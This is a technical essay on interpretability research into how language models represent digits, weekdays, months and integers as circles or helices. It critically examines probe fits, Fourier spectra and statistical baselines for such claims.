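Levy and Geva (2025) began *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by examining models' arithmetic errors. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. A model that stored each number as a point on a line and read it off with some noise would more often be wrong by one or two.

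The model's comparisons of numbers followed the same pattern. Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed, so numbers several hundred apart were no easier to compare than numbers a few units apart.

Levy and Geva therefore tested whether models store a number as separate digits, each on its own circle. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, without any surrounding text, and recorded the activation at the last token. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the two models have to assemble a number's value from different pieces.

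For each digit position and each layer, they fitted a circular probe. This is a decoding fit, like the weekday probe, with the target

[cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b)]

where d is the digit and b is the base. In base 10, the tens digit of 47 has the target (−0.81, 0.59), at 144°, and the units digit has (−0.31, −0.95), at 252°. To decode a number, the researcher computes the angle of each probe's output, converts it into a digit and strings the digits together.

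Levy and Geva's probe for the units digit predicts the same pair of coordinates that the helix uses for period 10, but it predicts them from the activations, while the helix fit predicts the activations from the coordinates. The digit probes also had no PCA step. Each coordinate had 4,096 weights and only 1,800 training numbers, so a probe could fit those numbers without finding a real pattern, and the test is how well it predicts the 200 numbers that Levy and Geva held out.

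They repeated the fit in every base from 2 to 14 and in bases 1000 and 2000. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was right.

| Base | Llama 3 8B, average over layers | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average over layers | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Others from 3 to 14 | 0.05 to 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
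| 1000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The averages leave out the earliest layers, where models are still combining the tokens of multi-token numbers. Levy and Geva report these accuracies only for whole numbers, not for each digit. A number is correct only if all its digits are, so the accuracy for each base-10 digit must be at least 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, the probes recovered every held-out number.

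The other bases serve as a control. A probe with 4,096 weights has just as much freedom in base 7 as in base 10, so flexibility can't explain why only base 10 and, to a lesser degree, base 5 succeed. Smaller bases are at a slight disadvantage, because a number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2 and only four in base 10, and each extra digit is another chance for error. Base 2000 fails because it puts all the numbers on one circle, 0.18° apart compared with 36° for the digits in base 10, so a tiny error in the angle gives the wrong number.

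The design also can't show that a model treats the digits as separate units. On the helix's circle of period 100, the numbers from 40 to 49 lie between 144° and 176.4°. If a probe turned that circle back by 16.2°, each of those numbers would lie within 18° of 144°, the target for a tens digit of 4, and the same is true of every other group of ten. A probe could therefore read the tens digit perfectly from a smooth circle. The helix and the digit circles may be two descriptions of much the same geometry. They differ mainly over 49 and 50, which are neighbours on the helix but a full digit apart on the digit circles.

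Levy and Geva's probes, trained on numerals, also decoded the number words "zero" to "fifty" with 68.6% accuracy at Llama's layer 14. Levy and Geva also tried to change digits in the model. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the part of the layer 3 activation that lies along the two directions of one digit's probe, and multiplied it by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The reversal should move the digit to the opposite side of its circle, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325.

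The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, for instance with the right digit off by one. An equivalent change along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time, and a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. But an intervention that scrambled one digit and left the others alone would also give the intended number about 10% of the time, and would come within one step at most 30% of the time. The exact scores therefore show that the probe's directions affect one digit at a time, and only the close answers suggest that the digit moves to the opposite side of a circle.

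Both groups suspect that models use circles because circles resist noise. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a line, but on a circle it is too small to change any single digit to the next one. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people using decimal digits instead of a slide rule.

Both sets of fits use bare numbers or sums, which are easy to control but may make the fits less general. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested probes built from sine waves on numbers in ordinary text about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. In six models, the probes usually decoded numbers absent from their training data with more than 90% accuracy, though they did worse in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on synthetic arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts did not generalize to ordinary text.

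## How much of the shape does the fit supply by itself?

Every fit described so far starts from a shape a researcher chose, so the fitting procedure itself produces part of the agreement between shape and activations. For circles and helices, the size of that part can be calculated algebraically. The derivations below are original unless a source is named. They apply to activations averaged by label, with each label counted once and a constant included in every fit.

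### Seven averages always make three circles

Take any seven weekday averages, with Monday as a = 0. In each dimension of activation space they supply seven numbers, and a constant, three cosines and three sines supply seven functions:

m_a = c₀ + Σ_k [u_k·cos(2πka/7) + v_k·sin(2πka/7)], for k = 1, 2 and 3

No two of these functions are correlated over the seven days, so exactly one set of weights reproduces the seven averages without error. This is true for any averages, including random ones. The frequency k is the number of times the curve goes round in a week. Frequencies above 3 add nothing, because at whole days a wave of frequency 4 takes the same values as a wave of frequency 3 running backwards.

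So every set of seven averages contains a weekday circle, in the sense that frequency 1 is always one of the terms (unless its weights happen to be zero). The claim that weekdays form a circle can only mean that frequency 1 holds most of the variance. The variance of the averages is

V = ½·Σ_k (‖u_k‖² + ‖v_k‖²)

and the R-squared of a weekday-circle encoding fit is the k = 1 part of this sum divided by V. The other two frequencies are also rings, but in a different order. On the frequency 2 ring, the neighbours run Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. A model whose averages lay perfectly on that ring would score 0 on the weekday circle.

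A high share of the variance at frequency 1 isn't enough to show a circle either. If a model stored only whether a day falls on the weekend, its averages would occupy two points, one for Monday to Friday and one for Saturday and Sunday. Frequency 1 would still account for 65% of the variance, with 31% at frequency 2 and 4% at frequency 3. The weekday circle would therefore have an R-squared of 0.65, even though u₁ and v₁ would point along the same line and the fitted "circle" would be a line segment. Anyone reporting a circle should also report whether u₁ and v₁ have similar lengths and are close to perpendicular.

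The same algebra applies to other label sets. A complete Fourier basis for the twelve months consists of a constant, five circles and one function that alternates between +1 and −1. For the integers from 0 to 99, it consists of a constant, 49 circles and the alternating function.

### Days with no circular structure

Suppose a model treats the seven days as unrelated categories, each equally far from all the others, so that Tuesday is no closer to Monday than to Friday. The average activations for the days can then sit at the ends of seven perpendicular axes, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on.

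A linear probe can map one-hot vectors for the seven days of the week onto a regular heptagon, with the days in any order. The probe is a matrix P with two rows and seven columns, where each day's column holds the cosine and sine of its angle on the heptagon. Multiplying P by Monday's vector picks out Monday's column, which is Monday's target point. The two rows of P are perpendicular and equally long, so the heptagon is an orthogonal projection of the seven points, apart from its size.

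There are 7! = 5,040 ways to arrange seven days in a row. A ring can start at any of the seven days and run in either direction, so 14 of these arrangements describe the same ring, which leaves 360 different orders. For each order, there is a plane onto which the equidistant averages project as a regular heptagon with the days in that order. Twelve months have 12!/24 = 19,958,400 different orders around a ring.

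In this case, each of the three frequencies accounts for exactly one third of the variance. Equidistant points vary equally in every direction of the six dimensions they span, and each frequency takes up two of those dimensions. For equidistant months, each of the five circles accounts for 2/11 of the variance and the alternating function for 1/11.

Unlike a probe, PCA is not fitted to the calendar order. These averages have the same variance in all six directions, so chance variation decides which plane the first two principal components span. The plots in which Engels and colleagues saw days and months in order along those components therefore provide evidence that a good probe score cannot.

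In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) analysed a simplified model of training in which the last layer's activations and the output vectors (one vector per word, used to turn activations into scores) can be chosen freely. They proved that if a group of words is interchangeable in the training data, as colours might be after "what is your favorite color?", the best output vectors for those words are equidistant. If the data instead have the symmetry of the week, so that moving every day forward by one leaves the set of predictions unchanged, the similarity between two days' vectors depends only on how far apart the days are. Both patterns appear approximately in the output vectors of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

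The second pattern is limited evidence for a circle, because equidistant words, whose similarity is the same at every separation, also satisfy it. The symmetry guarantees that each of the three frequencies forms a circle in its own plane, but it doesn't determine how strong each circle is.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embedding models, which learn vectors from how often words occur near each other. It proves that if the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components of the month vectors are cosines and sines of the calendar position. The strength of each cosine-sine pair is a Fourier coefficient of the curve that relates association to the time between months. In real text, an exponential decline fits this curve well, which makes the slowest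 wave the strongest.

Putting a small number of labels into this rule gives a range for the first circle:

| Labels | Share of variance in frequency 1 if association falls off at once | Share if it falls off very slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weekdays | 33% | 66% |
| 12 months | 18% | 63% |

The left-hand column is the equidistant case. At the other extreme, faster waves still account for about a third of the variance. If weekday vectors follow the theory, an encoding fit to their averages should score between 0.33 and 0.66, and a score near 1 would need a different explanation. The weekend example scores 0.65, so R-squared alone can't distinguish it from the theory's highest-scoring case.

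### The score of a random order

A natural baseline for any fit is the score it would get if the labels were randomly shuffled. The average score over all shuffles has a simple formula, which holds however the activations are distributed.

Suppose there are n labels, and the functions in the fit span p dimensions besides the constant. Least squares subtracts the overall mean from the n averages, then multiplies the results by an n-by-n matrix Π to get its predictions. Π depends only on the functions. Its diagonal entries add up to p, and each of its rows adds up to zero.

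Reordering the labels shuffles the rows and columns of Π in the same way. The average of Π over all possible orders therefore has the same value, p/n, in every diagonal position and one common value everywhere else. Since the rows still add up to zero, the common value must be −p/(n(n−1)). Multiplying the averages by this matrix simply scales them by

p/n + p/(n(n−1)) = p/(n−1)

R-squared is the share of the variance that Π retains, so its average over all orders is

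average R² = p/(n−1)

In a decoding fit, the probe predicts the label functions from the activations, so p is the number of activation dimensions it can use.

| Fit | Labels n | Dimensions p | Average R-squared in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle, encoding | 7 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Month circle, encoding | 12 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| Weekday circle, probe on five components | 7 | 5 | up to 5/6 = 0.83 |
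| Month circle, probe on five components | 12 | 5 | up to 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Helix with four periods, encoding | 100 | 8 | 8/99 = 0.08 |

The helix has nine functions but only eight dimensions, because sin(πa) is zero at every integer.

The entries for probes are upper limits for two reasons. Some of the five principal components may vary with the duration in the prompt and barely differ between days, which leaves fewer useful dimensions. Also, Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to 49 individual activations, and a probe's error on individual activations can't be smaller than its error on their averages.

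The weekday entry for encoding can be checked without matrices. For any order of the days, the frequency 2 and frequency 3 rings are the frequency 1 rings of two other orders. The 360 orders therefore fall into 120 groups of three. The three scores in each group add up to 1, so the average score over all the orders must be one third.

A weekday probe has almost enough inputs to fit the days in any order. Seven averages vary in at most six directions, so a probe with six independent inputs fits every order perfectly. A probe with five lacks one direction. In the worst case that direction lies entirely in the plane of the targets and the probe misses half of their variance, so its R-squared on the averages is at least 0.5, whatever the activations look like. In any least-squares fit, the predicted points reach, on average, a fraction R-squared of the way from the centre to their targets. A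 five-input probe trained on scrambled weekdays would therefore typically produce a ring, in the scrambled order, at about five sixths of full size.

Statisticians correct for this with the adjusted R-squared, which is zero on average for a random order:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)·(n − 1)/(n − 1 − p)

With five usable components and seven weekday averages, correcting for the number of predictors lowers a probe score of 0.90 to 0.40. The same correction lowers an encoding score of 0.90 to 0.85 for the weekday circle and to 0.89 for the helix fitted to integers.

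All of these figures come from reordering whole labels, so that every "Tuesday" activation moves to the same new day. Shuffling individual examples gives a much lower baseline. If a researcher randomly reassigned the targets of the 49 weekday prompts one prompt at a time, the formula would apply with n = 49, and a probe on five components would score about 5/48 = 0.10. A real score of 0.90 is far above 0.10 but only slightly above the 0.83 from reordering whole labels. Beating the lower baseline mostly shows that the activations distinguish the days at all, so activations with equidistant days would beat it easily.

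*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles labels between individual examples. Its probes predict a model's belief, meaning a set of probabilities over hidden states. The null test randomly shuffles the labels of the training examples, refits the probe with the same number of principal components, and scores it on an unshuffled test set. This suits the purpose of checking whether a linear map could fit any target, and it is a demanding test when there are many different belief values. When the labels are the seven days of the week, a shuffle of whole days is needed as well, and it takes little enough compute to run all 360 orders. At best, the calendar order beats the other 359, which would happen by chance once in 360 times.

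The formula also helps interpret published scores. Engels and colleagues used the 144 month prompts to regress the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) on indicators for the starting month and the duration. These indicators span 22 dimensions, so random labels would score 22/143 = 0.15 on average. One influential head scored 0.13, which is no evidence that it carried either quantity. Adding indicators for the answer raised its score to 0.52, well above the random-label average of 33/143 = 0.23.

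### Why a projected helix looks like a helix

The helix plots that Kantamneni and Tegmark made with the pseudoinverse C† have a related problem, in that the least-squares equations largely determine how such plots can look.

Write each activation as the fitted value plus a remainder:

h_a = C·B(a) + r_a

Here both the activations and the functions in B have had their means subtracted, and B leaves out the sine that is always zero. Least squares chooses C so that the remainder is uncorrelated with every function in B:

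Σ_a r_a·B(a)ᵀ = 0

If this sum weren't zero, changing C could reduce the error further. Now multiply the activation by C†. Because C†·C is the identity (as long as no column of C is a combination of the others), the result is

C†·h_a = B(a) + C†·r_a

The first term is the curve the researcher assumed. The second is scatter, which is uncorrelated with every function in B because r_a is. Regressing the plotted period-10 cosine on the functions in B would give a slope of exactly 1 on the true cosine and exactly 0 on each of the others. The points therefore follow the assumed helix on average, whether the activations come from a language model or a random number generator, and whether or not the integers are in order.

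Only the scatter can count as evidence in such a plot, and even small scatter can mislead. If the activations for 0 to 99 were equidistant, with no numerical structure, all 100 points would land exactly on the assumed curve with zero scatter, even though the fitted helix would account for only 8/99 of the variance. Kantamneni and Tegmark's plots also show group means, which average away some of the scatter that might otherwise be visible.

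A plot like this is more informative when shown with the share of variance that the helix explains, or with numbers left out of the fit. In the equidistant example, a left-out number would land at the centre of every circle, because its activation has nothing in common with the activations that determined C.

### The choice of periods

The researcher also chooses the periods of the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark added period 100 partly because of base 10. That period equals the range of the data, so its circle makes exactly one turn between 0 and 99.

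A single turn is hard to distinguish from a gentle bend. The sine of period 100 has a correlation of −0.78 with the straight line, and the cosine has a correlation of about 0.96 with a parabola centred on the middle of the range. Together with the line, they can approximate almost any slow curve, so a number line that bends slightly would produce large weights at period 100 even if the activations for 99 and 0 were far apart.

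This overlap comes from the range of integers, not from the model. The correlation between the line and a sine is roughly inversely proportional to the number of turns the sine makes over the range. For the period-100 sine, it would fall to about −0.39 over the integers 0 to 199. For the period-10 sine over 0 to 99, it is below 0.08 in size. A linear trend can therefore add little to the fit of the short-period terms, so the evidence that they belong in the helix is stronger.

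Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for period 100 from elsewhere in GPT-J that is stronger than the fit itself. They analysed the inputs to 4,587 influential neurons as a function of the sum a + b, and the most common periods were again 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sums run from 0 to 198, about two turns at period 100, so a plain drift would appear mainly as one longer wave.

The period-2 peak depends on how many integers go into the spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 360 integers because 360 has more divisors than 361. When they added one more, the peak disappeared.

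The transform can measure a period of exactly 2 with 360 values, but with 361 the nearest is about 2.006, and part of an even-odd pattern spills over into neighbouring periods. But a perfectly regular alternation would still keep about 64% of its height at the nearest period, so the spillover would shrink the peak without removing it. Kantamneni and Tegmark called this sensitivity to the number of values a limitation and described the Fourier analysis as preliminary. They kept period 2 because it mattered when they patched the fit into the model, and because many neurons later in the network respond to it.

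So three of the periods came from the spectrum, though one of them appeared there unreliably, and the fourth came from the number system. The choices are reasonable, but the spectrum and the fit use the same activations, so neither independently confirms the other.

### What shuffling and splitting rule out

The helix lost its effect on GPT-J's answers when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the integers in a random order. The formula for random orders predicts this, because a shuffled helix captures about 8% of the variance between numbers, and its fitted vector for 47 is therefore close to the average activation of all 100 numbers. The result shows that the helix's nine functions can't fit 100 activations in just any order.

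Shuffling destroys every kind of order in the data at once, including smoothness, repetition and size, so a fit that collapses after shuffling doesn't show that the shape is a helix. Fits using eight smooth bumps, or circles with a different set of periods, would also collapse, and might still do well on the true order. To choose between such shapes, we have to compare them directly on the same data, as in the addition comparison where the polynomial fit far worse than the helix.

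For weekdays the same control would be much weaker, because a probe on five components can also fit scrambled days well.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's other control left a fifth of the integers out of the fit, and the helix and the circles still beat the PCA baseline on those integers. Unstructured activations would fail this test, because the fit would contain no information specific to the missing numbers. But the missing numbers were scattered among those used in the fit. If 47 is missing, most of 46, 48, 37 and 57 are usually present, and any shape that varies smoothly and repeats every ten could fill the gap. So the control tests interpolation, not whether the pattern continues beyond 99.

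With weekdays, leaving out one day at a time has an exact answer. When a regression includes a constant, a cosine and a sine over seven evenly spaced days, each day has the same influence on its own prediction, 3/7. Leaving a day out then multiplies its error by 7/4. Predicting the day from the mean of the other six multiplies the baseline error by 7/6. Dividing the two and squaring gives

held-out R² = 1 − (9/4)·(1 − R²)

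where R² is the ordinary score of the circle on all seven averages. Equidistant days have an R² of 1/3 and a held-out score of −0.5, so the circle predicts the missing day worse than the mean does. The held-out score becomes positive only when the ordinary score exceeds 5/9, or 0.56. An ordinary score of 0.66, the most that the exponential theory allows, gives a held-out score of only about 0.24. For the helix, the factor of 9/4 shrinks to roughly 1.2.

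Another baseline tests whether the structure depends on the trained layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on a trained model with probes on 100 copies that keep its trained input embeddings but have random weights in the layers. In a test on spatial information, probes on the raw embeddings reached an R-squared of about 0.45, and the trained model did clearly better than the randomised copies by the final layers. In a test on grammatical categories, the trained model had a statistically significant advantage only in the middle layers.

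With a shuffled-label control, we would attribute all of that structure to the model's processing, including what was already in its input vectors. This matters for weekdays and months because Karkada and colleagues found calendar circles even in simple word embedding models, which do no processing. A circle at layer 8 might be little more than a copy of one in the input vectors.

### The shortest tour

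Gupta and colleagues used a check that doesn't assume a circle, a period or any other function. They computed the distances between the seven weekday averages in the full activation space and looked for the shortest closed route that visits each one once. For every curve they fitted, the shortest route was the calendar order, from Monday through Sunday and back to Monday.

Seven points have 360 possible routes, so random distances would produce the calendar order once in 360 times. If the averages were equidistant, all the routes would have the same length and the test would give no answer. The result is direct evidence that neighbouring days have similar representations, and it doesn't depend on the regression or the choice of a plane. The averages kept their calendar order at all 27 layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B. This is weaker evidence than 27 independent successes, because each layer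 adds to the activation it receives from the layer below.

The shortest tour through the day averages tests the order of the days, not the shape of the route. The averages span six dimensions, so the route need not lie in a plane. An open horseshoe with Monday and Sunday at opposite tips would also give the calendar order, because the shortest tour would follow the arc and then jump across the gap.

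Gupta and colleagues' angle measurements make a horseshoe unlikely. In the plane where weekdays vary most, neighbouring days were about 44° to 60° apart, compared with 51° for a regular heptagon. Sunday and Monday are no further apart than other neighbouring days, so the loop closes, though its spacing is uneven.

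## Does a peak in the Fourier spectrum mean the model has a circle of numbers?

The helix's short periods came from peaks in a Fourier spectrum, so the case for circles of integers depends partly on what such a peak shows. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in almost every model that researchers have examined. They also appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, and those counts can't contain a circle because they give only one value per number.

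### The earlier finding

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analysed the input embeddings of the integers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model. Their Fourier spectrum had outliers at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar patterns.

The peaks came from training on ordinary text. After further training on addition, the pretrained GPT-2-XL got 99.7% of held-out sums right. The same architecture trained on addition from random weights had no peaks and got 94.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by one or two. The much smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

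Zhou and colleagues also removed the slow waves from the fine-tuned model's MLP outputs. Accuracy fell to 36% and the errors were multiples of 10, so the model still got the last digit right. When they instead removed the fast waves from the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78% and every error was smaller than 6. This is good evidence that the model uses periodic information to add, but it doesn't establish what shape the model stores that information in.

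### The spectrum as a series of fits

For N numbers with embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1), the discrete Fourier transform at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N)·Σ_n e(n)·exp(−2πiνn), with ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N−1)/N

The complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so F_ν measures how strongly the embeddings follow a wave that repeats every 1/ν integers. F_ν is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, and the power ‖F_ν‖² is the sum of the squared magnitudes of these entries.

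This is closely related to the encoding fits for weekdays and integers. If T divides N and is greater than 2, a circle of period T fitted to the embeddings has

R² = 2·‖F_(1/T)‖² / (total power at all frequencies except 0)

A spectrum is therefore a series of circle fits, one for each period. The researcher no longer picks the period but still supplies the labels, because n is the number's place in the sequence. Shuffling the numbers leaves the total power unchanged and spreads it, on average, evenly over the N − 1 non-zero frequencies, so a peak shows that the embeddings depend on numerical order.

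Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested the dependence on order. Their probe, built from sine waves, recovered the exact integer from most models' embeddings with near-perfect accuracy, but scored zero when they randomly shuffled the embeddings. An exception to the usual pattern was OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose embeddings showed little sign of waves even though it got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

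Where the waves exist, they are very similar from model to model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* compared the strongest frequencies in eight models and found that all eight had the same top 63. There was no such agreement for randomly chosen word pieces. The researchers picked 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little.

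The power at a given period can't distinguish a circle from a single coordinate that rises and falls, and neither can the R-squared of a weekday circle.

### Power is not enough

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the peaks in a much wider range of systems. They were at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in the older word vectors GloVe and FastText. The raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text had the same peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

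They then asked whether a linear probe could read off n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. The relevant quantity is the total power at period T and its harmonics, the faster waves that also repeat every T integers:

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖²

Group the numbers by remainder and average the embeddings in each group. Φ_T/N is then exactly the variance of the group averages. The theorem of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

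- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
- However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings with that much power for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than an arbitrarily small margin.

The first part is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the values 0, 0 and 3, and three odd numbers all have the value 1. Both averages are 1, so Φ_2 = 0, but the rule "below 0.5 is even" gets five of the six right. The conclusion does hold for the paper's probe, a logistic regression, because when equally large groups have the same average, the best logistic regression gives every group the same probability.

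To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues constructed embeddings with a single dimension,

e(n) = A·r + B·m

where r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. Take T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 9:

| | Even numbers (0, 2, 4, 6, 8) | Odd numbers (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | Φ_2 | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 2.5 | 100% |
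| B = 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5, 7 | 2.5 | 60% |

In both rows the odd average is exactly 1 above the even average, so the power is the same. The two groups are far apart when B = 0.1 but alternate along the line when B = 1.5, so any threshold then leaves a mixture on at least one side. Accuracy can be at most 1/T + (T−1)/N, which is 10.9% for the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999.

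The theorem is about power, but a peak is power that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies. With B = 1.5 there is a small peak, with 1.6 times the power at the next frequency. With B = 2 the formula gives e(n) = n, a number line. Its Φ_2 is still 2.5, but it has no peak because a line's power declines smoothly from low to high frequencies.

Whether a probe succeeds depends on the ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them, along the best direction. In the example, the variance between groups is 0.25 in both rows, but the variance within groups is 0.02 when B = 0.1 and 4.5 when B = 1.5. The spectrum can't give this ratio for real embeddings, because it sums power over all dimensions and so doesn't show which directions contain the signal and which contain the noise.

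### The same peaks, different probes

Fu and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, in which every integer from 0 to 999 was a single token. They scored the probes on held-out numbers with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100:

κ = 100·(accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T)

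| System | κ for n mod 2 | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | chance | chance |
| Raw frequency of each number | chance | chance |

A κ of 85 for n mod 10 means the probe got the last digit right about 87% of the time. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its separation along the best direction was about a hundred times smaller. Making the LSTM shallower didn't help. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised κ to 85 for n mod 2 and 39 for n mod 10.

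The researchers then kept the transformer and changed what it could learn from the text:

| Change to the training | What it removed | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Some interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | Long context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | Most interaction between numbers | 53.0 |
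| Only 1 number visible at a time | All interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | All context except the previous token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | The link between a number and its surrounding words | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Everything except frequency | chance |

The spectra were nearly identical in every row. The peaks appeared even in the last row, where the text contained no information about how numbers relate to each other or to words. A peak may therefore show only that some numbers are more common than others.

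When Fu and colleagues trained both models further on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. The difference can't be credited to remainders alone, because redrawing the numbers also destroyed everything else a model could learn about them from the text.

The LSTM's failure doesn't carry over to widely used large models. In eight released models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 98 for n mod 2, n mod 5 and n mod 10. A linear probe can read the last digit from these embeddings, but that isn't evidence of a circle.

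### The last digit produces the peaks by itself

Suppose a model gives each last digit its own vector, so that 7, 17 and 47 share one embedding. The embeddings then repeat every ten integers, whatever the ten vectors are, so all their power is at multiples of the frequency 1/10, which correspond to periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. If the ten vectors are all equally far from each other, the power is the same at all five periods. A linear probe would still read the last digit perfectly.

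Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 therefore can't separate a circle from ten unrelated vectors. Other periods can help, because different codes for the last digit put their power in different places:

| Code for the last digit | 10 | 5 | 10/3 | 2.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits in a ring, in order | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ring of the remainders mod 5, plus a direction for even and odd | no | yes | no | no | yes |
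| Five unrelated vectors for the remainders mod 5, plus a direction for even and odd | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ten unrelated vectors | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Peaks that Zhou and colleagues named in GPT-2-XL's embeddings | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

GPT-2-XL doesn't match any of the simple codes. The peak at 2.5 rules out a code made only of rings with periods 2, 5 and 10. The absence of 10/3 from the named peaks is weaker evidence against ten unrelated vectors, since a period can have some power without standing out enough to be named. Zhou and colleagues did name a peak near 3.3 elsewhere, in the contributions that layers make to the output scores when the model multiplies.

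Other papers report less detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark named only periods 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J, although a transform of 360 values also measures periods 10/3 and 2.5 exactly. Fu and colleagues also focused on 2, 5 and 10, and their Φ_10 adds up all the harmonics, so it has the same value for a ring and for ten unrelated vectors with the same variance. Reporting the height of each of the five peaks would be an easy improvement.

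The activations of one network have a shape close to the second row of the table. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a two-layer transformer that had learned to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly. In the first three principal components of its final activations, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism instead of a single ring, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on a parallel one. Each digit is directly opposite the digit that differs from it by 5, and the neighbours of 0 on its own pentagon are 4 and 6.

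Following Kantamneni and Tegmark, Bai and colleagues fitted the activations with a constant and waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, and reported that these six functions reconstructed them well. They chose to leave out periods 10/3 and 2.5, so any structure at those periods would have appeared only as fitting error.

Even a successful circular probe doesn't show that a model has a circle of numbers. Fu and colleagues trained a circular probe on the embeddings of a model that had learned nine-digit addition from scratch, and it identified the last digit of held-out numbers 84% of the time. For a model trained on three-digit addition, the accuracy was 11%, about the same as guessing. The contrast shows that the training task matters, but the probe would also succeed if the ten last digits were represented by unrelated vectors, just as it would with equidistant weekdays.

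### Predicting a circle from text

A different kind of evidence comes from working out in advance what shape the training text should produce. The theory of Karkada and colleagues does this for months. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

This is positive when the words occur together more often than chance and negative when they occur together less often. Simple word embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate M.

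If M depends only on the gap between two months, the calendar circles follow. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the principal directions of any such table are the Fourier waves.

With the exponential decline that fits real text, the power of the wave that goes round n times a year is approximately proportional to

2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is the time scale of the decline, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the once-a-year circle has about 3.7 times the power of the twice-a-year circle. This formula has a single free parameter, while an encoding fit of one circle in a space of 4,096 dimensions has thousands of weights.

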